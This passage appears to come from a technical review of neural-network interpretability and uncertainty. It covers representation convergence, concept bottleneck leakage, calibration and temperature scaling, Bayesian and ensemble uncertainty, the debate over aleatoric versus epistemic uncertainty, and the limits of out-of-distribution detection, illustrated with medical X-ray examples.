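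Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to shared content. CKA rises with the number of activations per item. Two unrelated tables of random numbers score about 0.5 when they have as many columns (activations) as rows (items). Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Width affects neighbour overlap less. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is only about 1%.

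Their correction shuffles the items so that photographs no longer match their captions, and recalculates the score many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

With a τ of 0.5, the correction turns a raw score of 0.6 into 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

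Researchers still disagree about whether the representations of different networks converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, which leaves overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement reflects spurious correlations. Model stitching, a more practical test, feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous check of whether two representations are interchangeable.

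The networks do seem to agree on which items are neighbours, but that doesn't show they are right. Several networks trained on the same pneumonia records could all place asthmatics among the low-risk patients, and comparing the networks would not reveal the error.

### Putting human concepts into the network

Designers can also require a network to use human concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts named concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the answer from those concepts. People choose the concepts and usually label them in the training examples.

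Suppose such a model estimates the risk of death from a chest X-ray using two concepts, with invented weights:

s = −3 + 1.5 × (fluid around the lung) + 2 × (several lobes affected).

For one patient, the first part gives 0.9 for fluid and 0.1 for several lobes. The score is −3 + 1.35 + 0.2 = −1.45, which the formula from the pneumonia model turns into a risk of 19%. A radiologist sees that several lobes are affected and corrects the 0.1 to 1, which she can do without knowing anything about the network's millions of other numbers. This raises the score to 0.35 and the risk to 59%.

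The correction works only if the value for a concept means what its name says. During training, the first part can learn to give 0.10 for some patients and 0.14 for others, and a flexible second part can learn to treat the difference as a sign of something that isn't on the list. This is called leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

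If no predictor could exceed 80% accuracy from the true concepts and the model reaches 84%, leakage accounts for the extra four points. When the radiologist corrects a concept's value to 1, she also erases the leaked information, so an accurate correction can make the final answer worse.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for hidden signals but lowers accuracy. In tests on photographs of birds and other animals, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that models with rounded concepts start out far less accurate than its own models, which penalise surplus information without rounding. The rounded models also improve much more slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts, though they reach high accuracy once most have been corrected. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the chosen list of concepts limits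 how far any design can avoid this trade-off.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. Models given only 22 concepts for identifying birds could stay accurate and still respond well to corrections if they let extra information through and the corrections didn't overwrite it. This may be more suitable for identifying birds than for medicine, where a doctor would want to know what the extra information is.

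Leakage can also help reveal a gap in a supplied list of concepts. If a model does better than the listed concepts should allow, the images contain something predictive that nobody listed. The size of the improvement isn't enough to identify what was missing. It might be a real sign of disease, or a breathing tube that marks patients whom doctors already considered gravely ill. Someone who knows the hospital would have to find out which.

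## How can a neural network estimate what its data did not teach it?

Nobody can inspect a network's representations every time a patient arrives. Doctors normally see only the output, a probability for each possible answer. The network computes a score z for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

These probabilities add up to 1 for any input. If a network has learned to tell bacterial from viral pneumonia and someone gives it an X-ray of a broken wrist, it still divides all the probability between those two diagnoses, and the formula does not require an even split. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters. With most of the methods they tried, the networks confidently identified the letters as digits.

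A predicted probability of 50% is also hard to interpret. If a network predicts this risk of death for a patient, perhaps half of the similar patients in its data died, or perhaps the data contained no similar patients. A doctor would want to know which is true but can't tell from the probability alone.

### Overconfidence and a simple correction

A network's probabilities can be wrong even for familiar inputs. In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sorted a network's predictions into 15 groups by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

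ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 600 predictions at an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are right, and 400 at 70%, of which 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.53%. Guo and colleagues could not establish the cause, but ECE grew when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still lower its training loss (the same logarithmic loss that language models use) by becoming more confident. During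 one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number T after training:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two classes have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 95%. Dividing both scores by T = 2 lowers that to 82%. The designers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held back from training, which takes a fraction of a second. Dividing by T doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-back examples and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

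Because T is the same for every input, it can correct a network that is overconfident on average but can't identify the one unfamiliar X-ray. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists "no epistemic awareness" among the weaknesses of such corrections.

The 2017 finding no longer describes networks in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newer designs of its time, such as Vision Transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found the opposite fault in a still newer group of networks, which were right more often than their confidence implied. On ImageNet, one of these networks, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's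 ECE to 1.6%.

Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, and the ranking changed. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four sets, regardless of generation. A hospital therefore can't infer a network's calibration from its generation or its results on ordinary photographs, and has to measure calibration on images of the hospital's own patients.

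### Many models that fit the same data

Training ends with one setting of the parameters, but many other settings would have fitted the data about as well. Bayesian statistics keeps all of them and weights each by its plausibility:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ).

Here θ is a complete setting of the parameters, D is the training data, p(θ) is how plausible the setting was before anyone saw the data, and p(D | θ) is how well it fits them. The prediction for a new input x is the weighted average over all settings:

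p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ.

If the records include thousands of 70-year-olds with a fever, every setting that fits the records must predict roughly the same risk for the next such patient. But if only three patients in the records have a certain rare cancer, the settings can disagree widely about the next patient who has it. The size of this disagreement can measure what the data did not teach.

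To measure it, researchers commonly use entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

The expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The mutual information is the rest of the total entropy, which is zero if all the models agree and grows as their predictions move apart. Researchers usually interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

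Suppose there are only two models, both equally plausible. For Mr Jones, one predicts a 0.9 risk of death and the other predicts 0.1. For Mrs Smith, both predict 0.5.

| Patient | Predictions | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Jones | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Mrs Smith | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

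The models' predictions average to a 50% risk for both patients. Every model gives Mrs Smith a 50% risk, so finding out which model is right would not reduce the uncertainty about her. For Mr Jones, some models predict a high risk and the others a low one, so finding out which is right would remove over half of the uncertainty.

### Approximating the spread

Nobody can calculate the full average for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers use substitutes.

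A Gaussian process does without a list of parameters. The designers choose a kernel k, a formula for how closely the outputs for two inputs should agree, and the method works out which functions remain plausible given the training data. Its uncertainty about a new input x, before adding the noise of the outcome itself, is

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x,

where K holds the kernel values for every pair of training cases, k_x holds those between x and each training case, and σ² is the noise in the data. With one noise-free training case, a starting variance of 1 and a kernel value of r between the two inputs, this comes to 1 − r². A very similar input (r = 0.9) has a variance of 0.19, and a very different one (r = 0.1) has 0.99. Uncertainty thus rises with distance from the data, as it should.

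The drawback is that inverting K takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of cases, so ten times the data needs about a thousand times the computation. Ovadia and colleagues tried faster approximations but found them hard to train on 37 million advertising records or on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A common compromise, SNGP, puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network and constrains the earlier layers so that different inputs keep different representations. Without that constraint, the network could discard the difference between two X-rays, and the distance between them would be zero. People still have to supply the kernel, which includes an assumption about which inputs are similar.

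Dropout sampling takes much less computation. Many designers already use dropout during training, switching off a random selection of hidden units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally turned off when the network is in use, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and treating the varying outputs as the predictions of different models. This needs no extra training, though Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs for each image. Because all the sampled networks come from a single trained one, they tend to make similar errors. The spread of their predictions also depends on the dropout rate the designers chose. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the resulting ranges are often too narrow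 for inputs unlike any in the training data, when a warning would be most useful.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks can reach quite different solutions, so their errors overlap less than those of the dropout samples. Five networks, for example, take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. An ensemble is also only loosely Bayesian, because a few trained networks may not represent all the plausible ones in the right proportions.

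The Laplace approximation measures how sharply a trained network's loss rises when its weights move away from their final values. If the loss hardly changes in some direction, the data do not determine that combination of weights, so the method assigns it a wide spread, and it assigns a narrow one where the loss rises steeply. The result is a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, from which one can draw other plausible networks. For a million weights, the full table of curvatures would have a trillion entries, so people often apply the method to the last layer alone. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that this can give calibration close to that of an ensemble with almost no extra computation. But the last-layer version leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers, and much of what a network fails to learn is missing from those layers.

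Evidential networks try to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. In a common version, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes, and

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S, with S = Σ_j (e_j + 1) and uncertainty u = K / S.

If there is no evidence for either of two classes, each gets a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty, u, is 1. If there are 99 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 0.5, but u is only 0.01. Softmax can't distinguish between these two cases. Training is difficult because a label records only the correct class, not how much evidence there should have been. The amounts of evidence therefore depend heavily on the designers' choice of loss function.

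### Blurred photographs and unfamiliar topics

The best-known comparison of these methods is by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). They trained image classifiers in the ordinary way and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained a text classifier on posts from ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others. In a third test, they scrambled a growing share of the entries in advertising records.

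Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the inputs moved further from the training data. Good calibration on ordinary test data was a poor predictor of calibration on altered data. Temperature scaling worked well for slight damage but fell behind ensembles and dropout as the damage increased, and on the scrambled advertising records it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and on the newsgroup posts only they consistently assigned lower confidence to unfamiliar topics.

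Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks per ensemble, but five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original on heavily damaged images, so the ensembles' advantage did not come just from having more parameters. But dropout outperformed ensembles on the advertising records once more than 60% of the entries were scrambled. Variational inference, which learns a range for each weight during training, performed best on altered handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems.

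A later benchmark found smaller differences. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all based on the same 50-layer network, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones. Most methods, including ensembles and dropout, scored within 0.014 AUC of the ordinary network's own probabilities. Evidential networks scored considerably better, but they also made more classification errors, and their advantage disappeared in comparisons between networks of similar accuracy. A hospital trying to reduce wrong diagnoses would gain little from a network that makes more errors, even if it is better at flagging them.

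Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the size of the training set matters. On damaged ImageNet photographs, the uncertainty estimates separated right from wrong answers almost as well as on undamaged ones, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection, the estimates deteriorated along with the accuracy. The methods' rankings differed substantially between the two collections for nine of the 13 tasks. Many medical data sets are nearer in size to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet, so the ImageNet result may not apply to them.

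In the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues studied, accuracy falls faster than confidence as images become more damaged. This widens the gap between confidence and accuracy in a network that was initially overconfident, but narrows it in one that was underconfident, so the second network's expected calibration error (ECE) falls even as its predictions get worse. The shift towards overconfidence partly cancels the original underconfidence, so the lower ECE isn't evidence that the network detected the damage. Correcting the underconfidence removes this offset. In a network called EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and 3.4 points at the highest, compared with no correction.

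Researchers still treat ensembles as the benchmark for new methods. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* calls them one of the strongest baselines, but it cites the 2019 comparison in support, so the agreement among recent papers isn't independent confirmation. Ensembles are a sensible default if a hospital can run five networks, but the evidence doesn't show that they will beat a well-calibrated single network on that hospital's patients.

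### Do the two numbers measure different things?

Splitting the entropy is useful only if the two parts behave differently. An ambiguous photograph should have high expected entropy, and an unfamiliar one should have high mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both measures for 12 methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the two measures put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, but the team estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

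*VOLTA* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty better than three other methods. Yet on ImageNet, mutual information and expected entropy were almost perfectly correlated for some methods, including ensembles. Designers who used mutual information to decide which kinds of image to collect next would pick mostly the same ones as with expected entropy, including many that people also find ambiguous.

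Part of the reason is that the same limited data produce both estimates. A network trained on little data about a type of patient also has little basis for estimating how much their outcomes vary. Both estimates can change as more data arrive, even though the expected entropy is supposed to represent chance alone.

Mucsányi and colleagues got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by estimating ambiguity and unfamiliarity with different methods. They used the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions for ambiguity, and the distance between an image's representation and those of the training images for unfamiliarity. This distance was the best detector of damaged photographs, but its designers had tuned it on damage of the same severity, and it was no longer the best at the next level up.

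### Is the distinction itself at fault?

Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not be enough if researchers disagree about what the term means, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that they do. They give the example of a program that has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but can't tell which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum, one bit, if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if the term means how many models remain plausible, because only two are left out of infinitely many. Under a third definition, distance from the training data, the answer depends on what data the program has seen.

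Researchers also differ on what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If the true relationship is a curve and the designers allow only straight lines, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it.

Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is especially unsuitable for chatbots. If someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible given only those words, because release dates differ by country. But the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the person means, so whether the uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on whether the chatbot is going to ask.

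Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, is used for four quantities that can all differ: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the expected entropy under the current models, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. Mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate can be far off when data are scarce, even in simple cases where every calculation is exact.

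They propose starting from the decision. Let the loss be a number that measures how bad each outcome of an action would be. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the action that looks best under present beliefs, and its reducible part is the amount by which new data are expected to lower that loss:

expected reduction = h(beliefs now) − E[h(beliefs after new data)],

where h is the expected loss of the best action. If the task is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is −log p, h is the entropy.

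Suppose that, on the pneumonia ward, sending home a patient who then dies has a loss of 20, admitting one who would have survived at home has a loss of 1, and other outcomes have none. Admission is then the better choice whenever the risk of death exceeds about 5%. Mr Jones, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, has 0.53 bits of mutual information, but both predictions are above that threshold. Learning which model is right would not change the doctor's decision, so the expected reduction in loss is zero. A patient with predictions of 0.09 and 0.01 has only 0.03 bits of mutual information, but the predictions fall on either side of the threshold. Learning which model is right would lower the expected loss from 0.95 to about 0.56. A program that asked for help only when mutual information was high would ask about Mr Jones instead of this patient, even though only this patient's treatment could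 change.

The expected reduction also depends on which data people would collect and how the network would learn from them, and designers can usually only approximate both. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the two terms have too many meanings but proposes a different remedy, which adds a term for the bias of the model's predictions, measured against an outside standard. Without such a standard, a model's uncertainty is only a self-assessment, and Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise insist that it can't replace testing against real outcomes.

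*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual formula and the usual definition can conflict. It constructs a case in which the mutual information stays at one bit no matter how much ordinary data arrives, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. Something similar could happen with asthma. Suppose a program considered two models, one in which asthma itself protects patients and one in which prompt intensive care does. Both fit the hospital's records, but they make different predictions about an asthmatic who is sent home. As long as the hospital admits every asthmatic, more of its records won't show which model is right, but records from a hospital that treats asthmatics like everyone else might.

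### The case for keeping the distinction

Several researchers reply that the terms are clear once people specify the model and the inputs, and that it is no paradox for the boundary between them to shift when those choices change. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the true probability of each outcome given the recorded inputs. Recording another input, such as a laboratory result that distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia, can reduce it, but that changes the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also make the split depend on the chosen model.

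*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, defends the division on practical grounds: the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. If a request is ambiguous, the program should ask what the person means. If the program lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or pass the case on. The paper concedes that such programs also face at least three other sources of uncertainty that do not fit the division well.

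Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the terms but accept that they are useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label next, provided that people define them each time. Bickford Smith and colleagues, also critics, found that mutual information chose better examples than total entropy did, although it was often worse at estimating how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. They suggest that it works because it tracks what the model would learn about its parameters from the next example, and the choice concerns only that example.

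The defence justifies asking what would reduce the uncertainty, which a doctor needs to know whatever terms are used. It does much less to justify the numbers that current networks produce. Labelling 0.53 bits of uncertainty about a patient's risk "epistemic" suggests that more data would help, but the ImageNet correlations give little reason to trust that label until someone has checked it on similar patients.

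*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third kind, ontological uncertainty, about whether the variables and categories are adequate. The asthma records had this problem because they left out the speed of treatment. An ensemble might not have revealed the omission, since all its networks would have lacked that feature.

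## Which gaps can a system not detect?

A network can lack a feature that was in its input, because it may have discarded that feature on the way to its answer.

A network turns an input x into a representation z = E(x), and it usually computes both its answer and its uncertainty from z. The uncertainty score is then u(x) = g(E(x)) for some function g. If E(x₁) = E(x₂), then u(x₁) = u(x₂), whatever g is. Suppose x₁ is an X-ray of ordinary pneumonia and x₂ shows a disease that was not in the training data. If the network gives both the same representation, the score cannot flag the second without also flagging the first.

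Researchers call this feature collapse. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to explain why training allows it. Each case has two measurements, both usually within a few units of zero, and the right answer depends only on whether the first is positive, so a network can reach the best possible accuracy while ignoring the second. When a new case has the values 1 and 1,000, the training data can't determine whether the second value matters. If it is a blood test result, someone should look at it, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it.

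The same thing happens with photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks. It never had to tell cats from dogs, and its representations of the two overlapped heavily. A detector that used those representations to separate dogs from the familiar categories had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

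The argument applies only to scores computed from z. A score that uses the raw input, or another network's representation, may still separate the two cases. Real networks rarely give two inputs exactly the same representation, so in practice, detection depends on how much of the difference remains in z and whether a detector can find it.

### Confidence, distance and likelihood

An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that the training data did not cover. A system that fails to recognise such an input may answer without flagging a problem, as FourCastNet did with the strongest cyclones.

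The simplest detector flags an input when the network's highest probability falls below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that detectors of this type missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The highest probability measures how strongly a network favours one known label over the others. It is low for a familiar photograph that shows two objects from different categories, yet it was as high for pictures of striped textures as for familiar photographs. For familiar photographs that fitted several labels, the AUC for separating them from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6.

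Distance-based detectors compare an input's representation with those of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average representation of category c and Σ describes how the training representations spread around those averages. A difference counts for more in a direction in which the training images vary little. But only a few of the many directions help to identify any particular kind of unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues picked the most useful directions with the unfamiliar images in hand, the AUC rose by more than ten points on average. The best directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so designers who don't know what will turn up can't make this choice in advance.

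Likelihood-based detectors need no labels. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) for the training inputs, and the system rejects any input whose density is too low. This seems the most direct approach, because it estimates how probable the input itself is.

### House numbers that scored higher than familiar photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this approach with a generative network called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs show animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension,

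−log₂ p(x) / 3,072,

because each image consists of 3,072 numbers. A lower value means a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Over a whole image, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits in favour of the unfamiliar pictures.

Two other types of generative model had the same fault. A Glow network trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect did not work in reverse, since a network trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

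Feature collapse can't explain this failure, because Glow never gives two different inputs the same representation. Glow is invertible, meaning that the exact input can be recalculated from its representation. A detector can therefore fail even when the representation keeps all the information in the input.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the location and variance of the two sets of data and the curvature of the model's density. As a rough analogy, values packed tightly around the centre of a bell curve have a higher density than most values drawn from the curve, even if they come from a different source. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

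*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a second explanation, that typical inputs need not be the most likely. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But a real sequence will contain about 600 heads, so anyone who saw 1,000 would suspect a different coin. The paper's test checks whether an input's likelihood is in the usual range, so it can also flag values that are too high. It detected the unfamiliar pictures in several of the difficult cases, but it would still miss any with an ordinary likelihood.

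Li and colleagues object to the use of p(x) on more general grounds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x),

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values gives an AUC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, gives 0.92, because it treats every step to the right as less likely. But if the unfamiliar values were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUC would be 0.08.

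### What distance-preserving networks recover

If a network merges inputs because nothing in training prevents it, designers can add a constraint:

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖, with a > 0.

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the representation.

DUQ, the method in the 2020 paper on feature collapse, gives each category a centre and measures uncertainty as an input's distance from the nearest centre. During training, a penalty discourages outputs that react too little or too much to changes in the input. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, DUQ was certain only near the data. An ensemble was certain almost everywhere except along the boundary between the crescents, because its members were too alike. But van Amersfoort and colleagues admit their penalty controls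 sensitivity in only one direction at each point. Collapse in the other directions still seems mathematically possible, and they can't fully explain why the penalty works.

SNGP, the network with a Gaussian process on top, instead limits the weights in each layer and uses connections that carry a layer's input past it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested networks with and without such a constraint, both with a Gaussian process output, on telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. The unconstrained network had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance, while the constrained one reached 0.959. The two networks also differed in design, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. The unconstrained network still classified 93.6% of familiar photographs correctly, so its accuracy did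 not reveal that its uncertainty was useless for this task.

The same paper found that SNGP can become too confident in regions without data as its training set grows. With 1,000 training points, its uncertainty was appropriately wide in a region that contained no data. With a million points, but still none in that region, the uncertainty there was as narrow as it was among the data. This happens because SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features, and a large enough data set determines all their weights. Even so, the 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* counts SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network.

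People also have to decide how to measure distance. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that SNGP's constraint relies on the ordinary distance between lists of pixel values. Shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels may change those values more than a small tumour would. Reconstruction avoids this choice by training a second network to rebuild the input from the representation, which forces the first network to keep more information than its task requires. Postels and colleagues found that methods of both kinds detected unfamiliar images well, but the methods' uncertainty estimates tracked the networks' errors poorly as the images gradually changed.

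An ensemble helps only if at least one member keeps information that the others discard and its prediction changes as a result. Li and colleagues showed a further problem with Bayesian methods. As they gave a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks more training data, the range of plausible parameters narrowed, and the classifier became worse at detecting other objects. With unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty about its parameters would remain, even though it could still encounter unfamiliar objects.

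### A second representation

Another approach is to take the representation from a network trained on a much wider range of images. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains why a narrow training set causes trouble. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help the network choose a diagnosis. The paper proves that a network that compresses its input as far as its task allows would discard that information completely.

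They tested detectors on collections that each contain one kind of image, such as microscope images of colon tissue or satellite photographs. They held back a third of the categories in each collection to use as new categories of a familiar kind, and also used images of other kinds, such as handwritten digits. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. It covers ten collections and one of the network designs they tried.

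| Detector | Missed: other kinds of image | Missed: new categories of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Distance in the classifier's representation | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Distance in DINOv2's representation | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 first, then the classifier's | 2.5% | 64.3% |

DINOv2, which had learned from varied images, almost always detected when a picture was of the wrong kind. A hospital could use it to stop a photograph of a wrist from reaching a pneumonia network. But it missed four in five new categories within the same kind of picture, and the combined detector still missed nearly two-thirds. By analogy, an unfamiliar lung disease on a normal-looking chest X-ray would be much harder to detect than a photograph of a wrist.

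For the colon network, confidence missed 53.0% of images of other kinds, while the Mahalanobis distance in the same network's representation missed 12.5%. The network had evidently kept much of the information about the kind of image, but the confidence score did not use it. The experiments therefore don't show that classifiers lose all of this information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their detection results can't prove complete collapse. Their filter also did badly on photographs of rocks, because outliers in the training data, such as a picture of a marble countertop, had widened the range it treated as normal.

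### What theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) asked when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They identified a necessary condition for such learning and proved that in several settings no method can succeed. The two bell curves suggest why. The training data are the same whether the unfamiliar values will appear around 2 or around −2, but the best detector for one case is nearly the worst for the other. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

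Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because it required one number of training examples that would be enough in every situation. When they let the number depend on the situation, several of the negative results become positive. This gives a hospital only limited reassurance, because it may have enough data without being able to tell.

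*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that, without labels, detectors that update themselves as new cases arrive can't distinguish a drift in familiar data from the arrival of outliers that resemble the most extreme familiar cases. If a hospital's X-rays begin to score as slightly unusual, the cause could be a new scanner or a new disease, and somebody has to examine the patients to find out which.

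Li and colleagues conclude that common detectors test for the wrong thing. The detectors test whether an input produces an unusual representation or an uncertain answer in the network, not whether it comes from a different source than the training data. Li and colleagues also found problems with the usual remedies. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then put bottles and cans under "anything else", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Training a network to give uncertain answers on a large set of outliers improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. In medicine, a network trained this way would give better warnings about scans it isn't meant to read, but would be less accurate on scans from another hospital.

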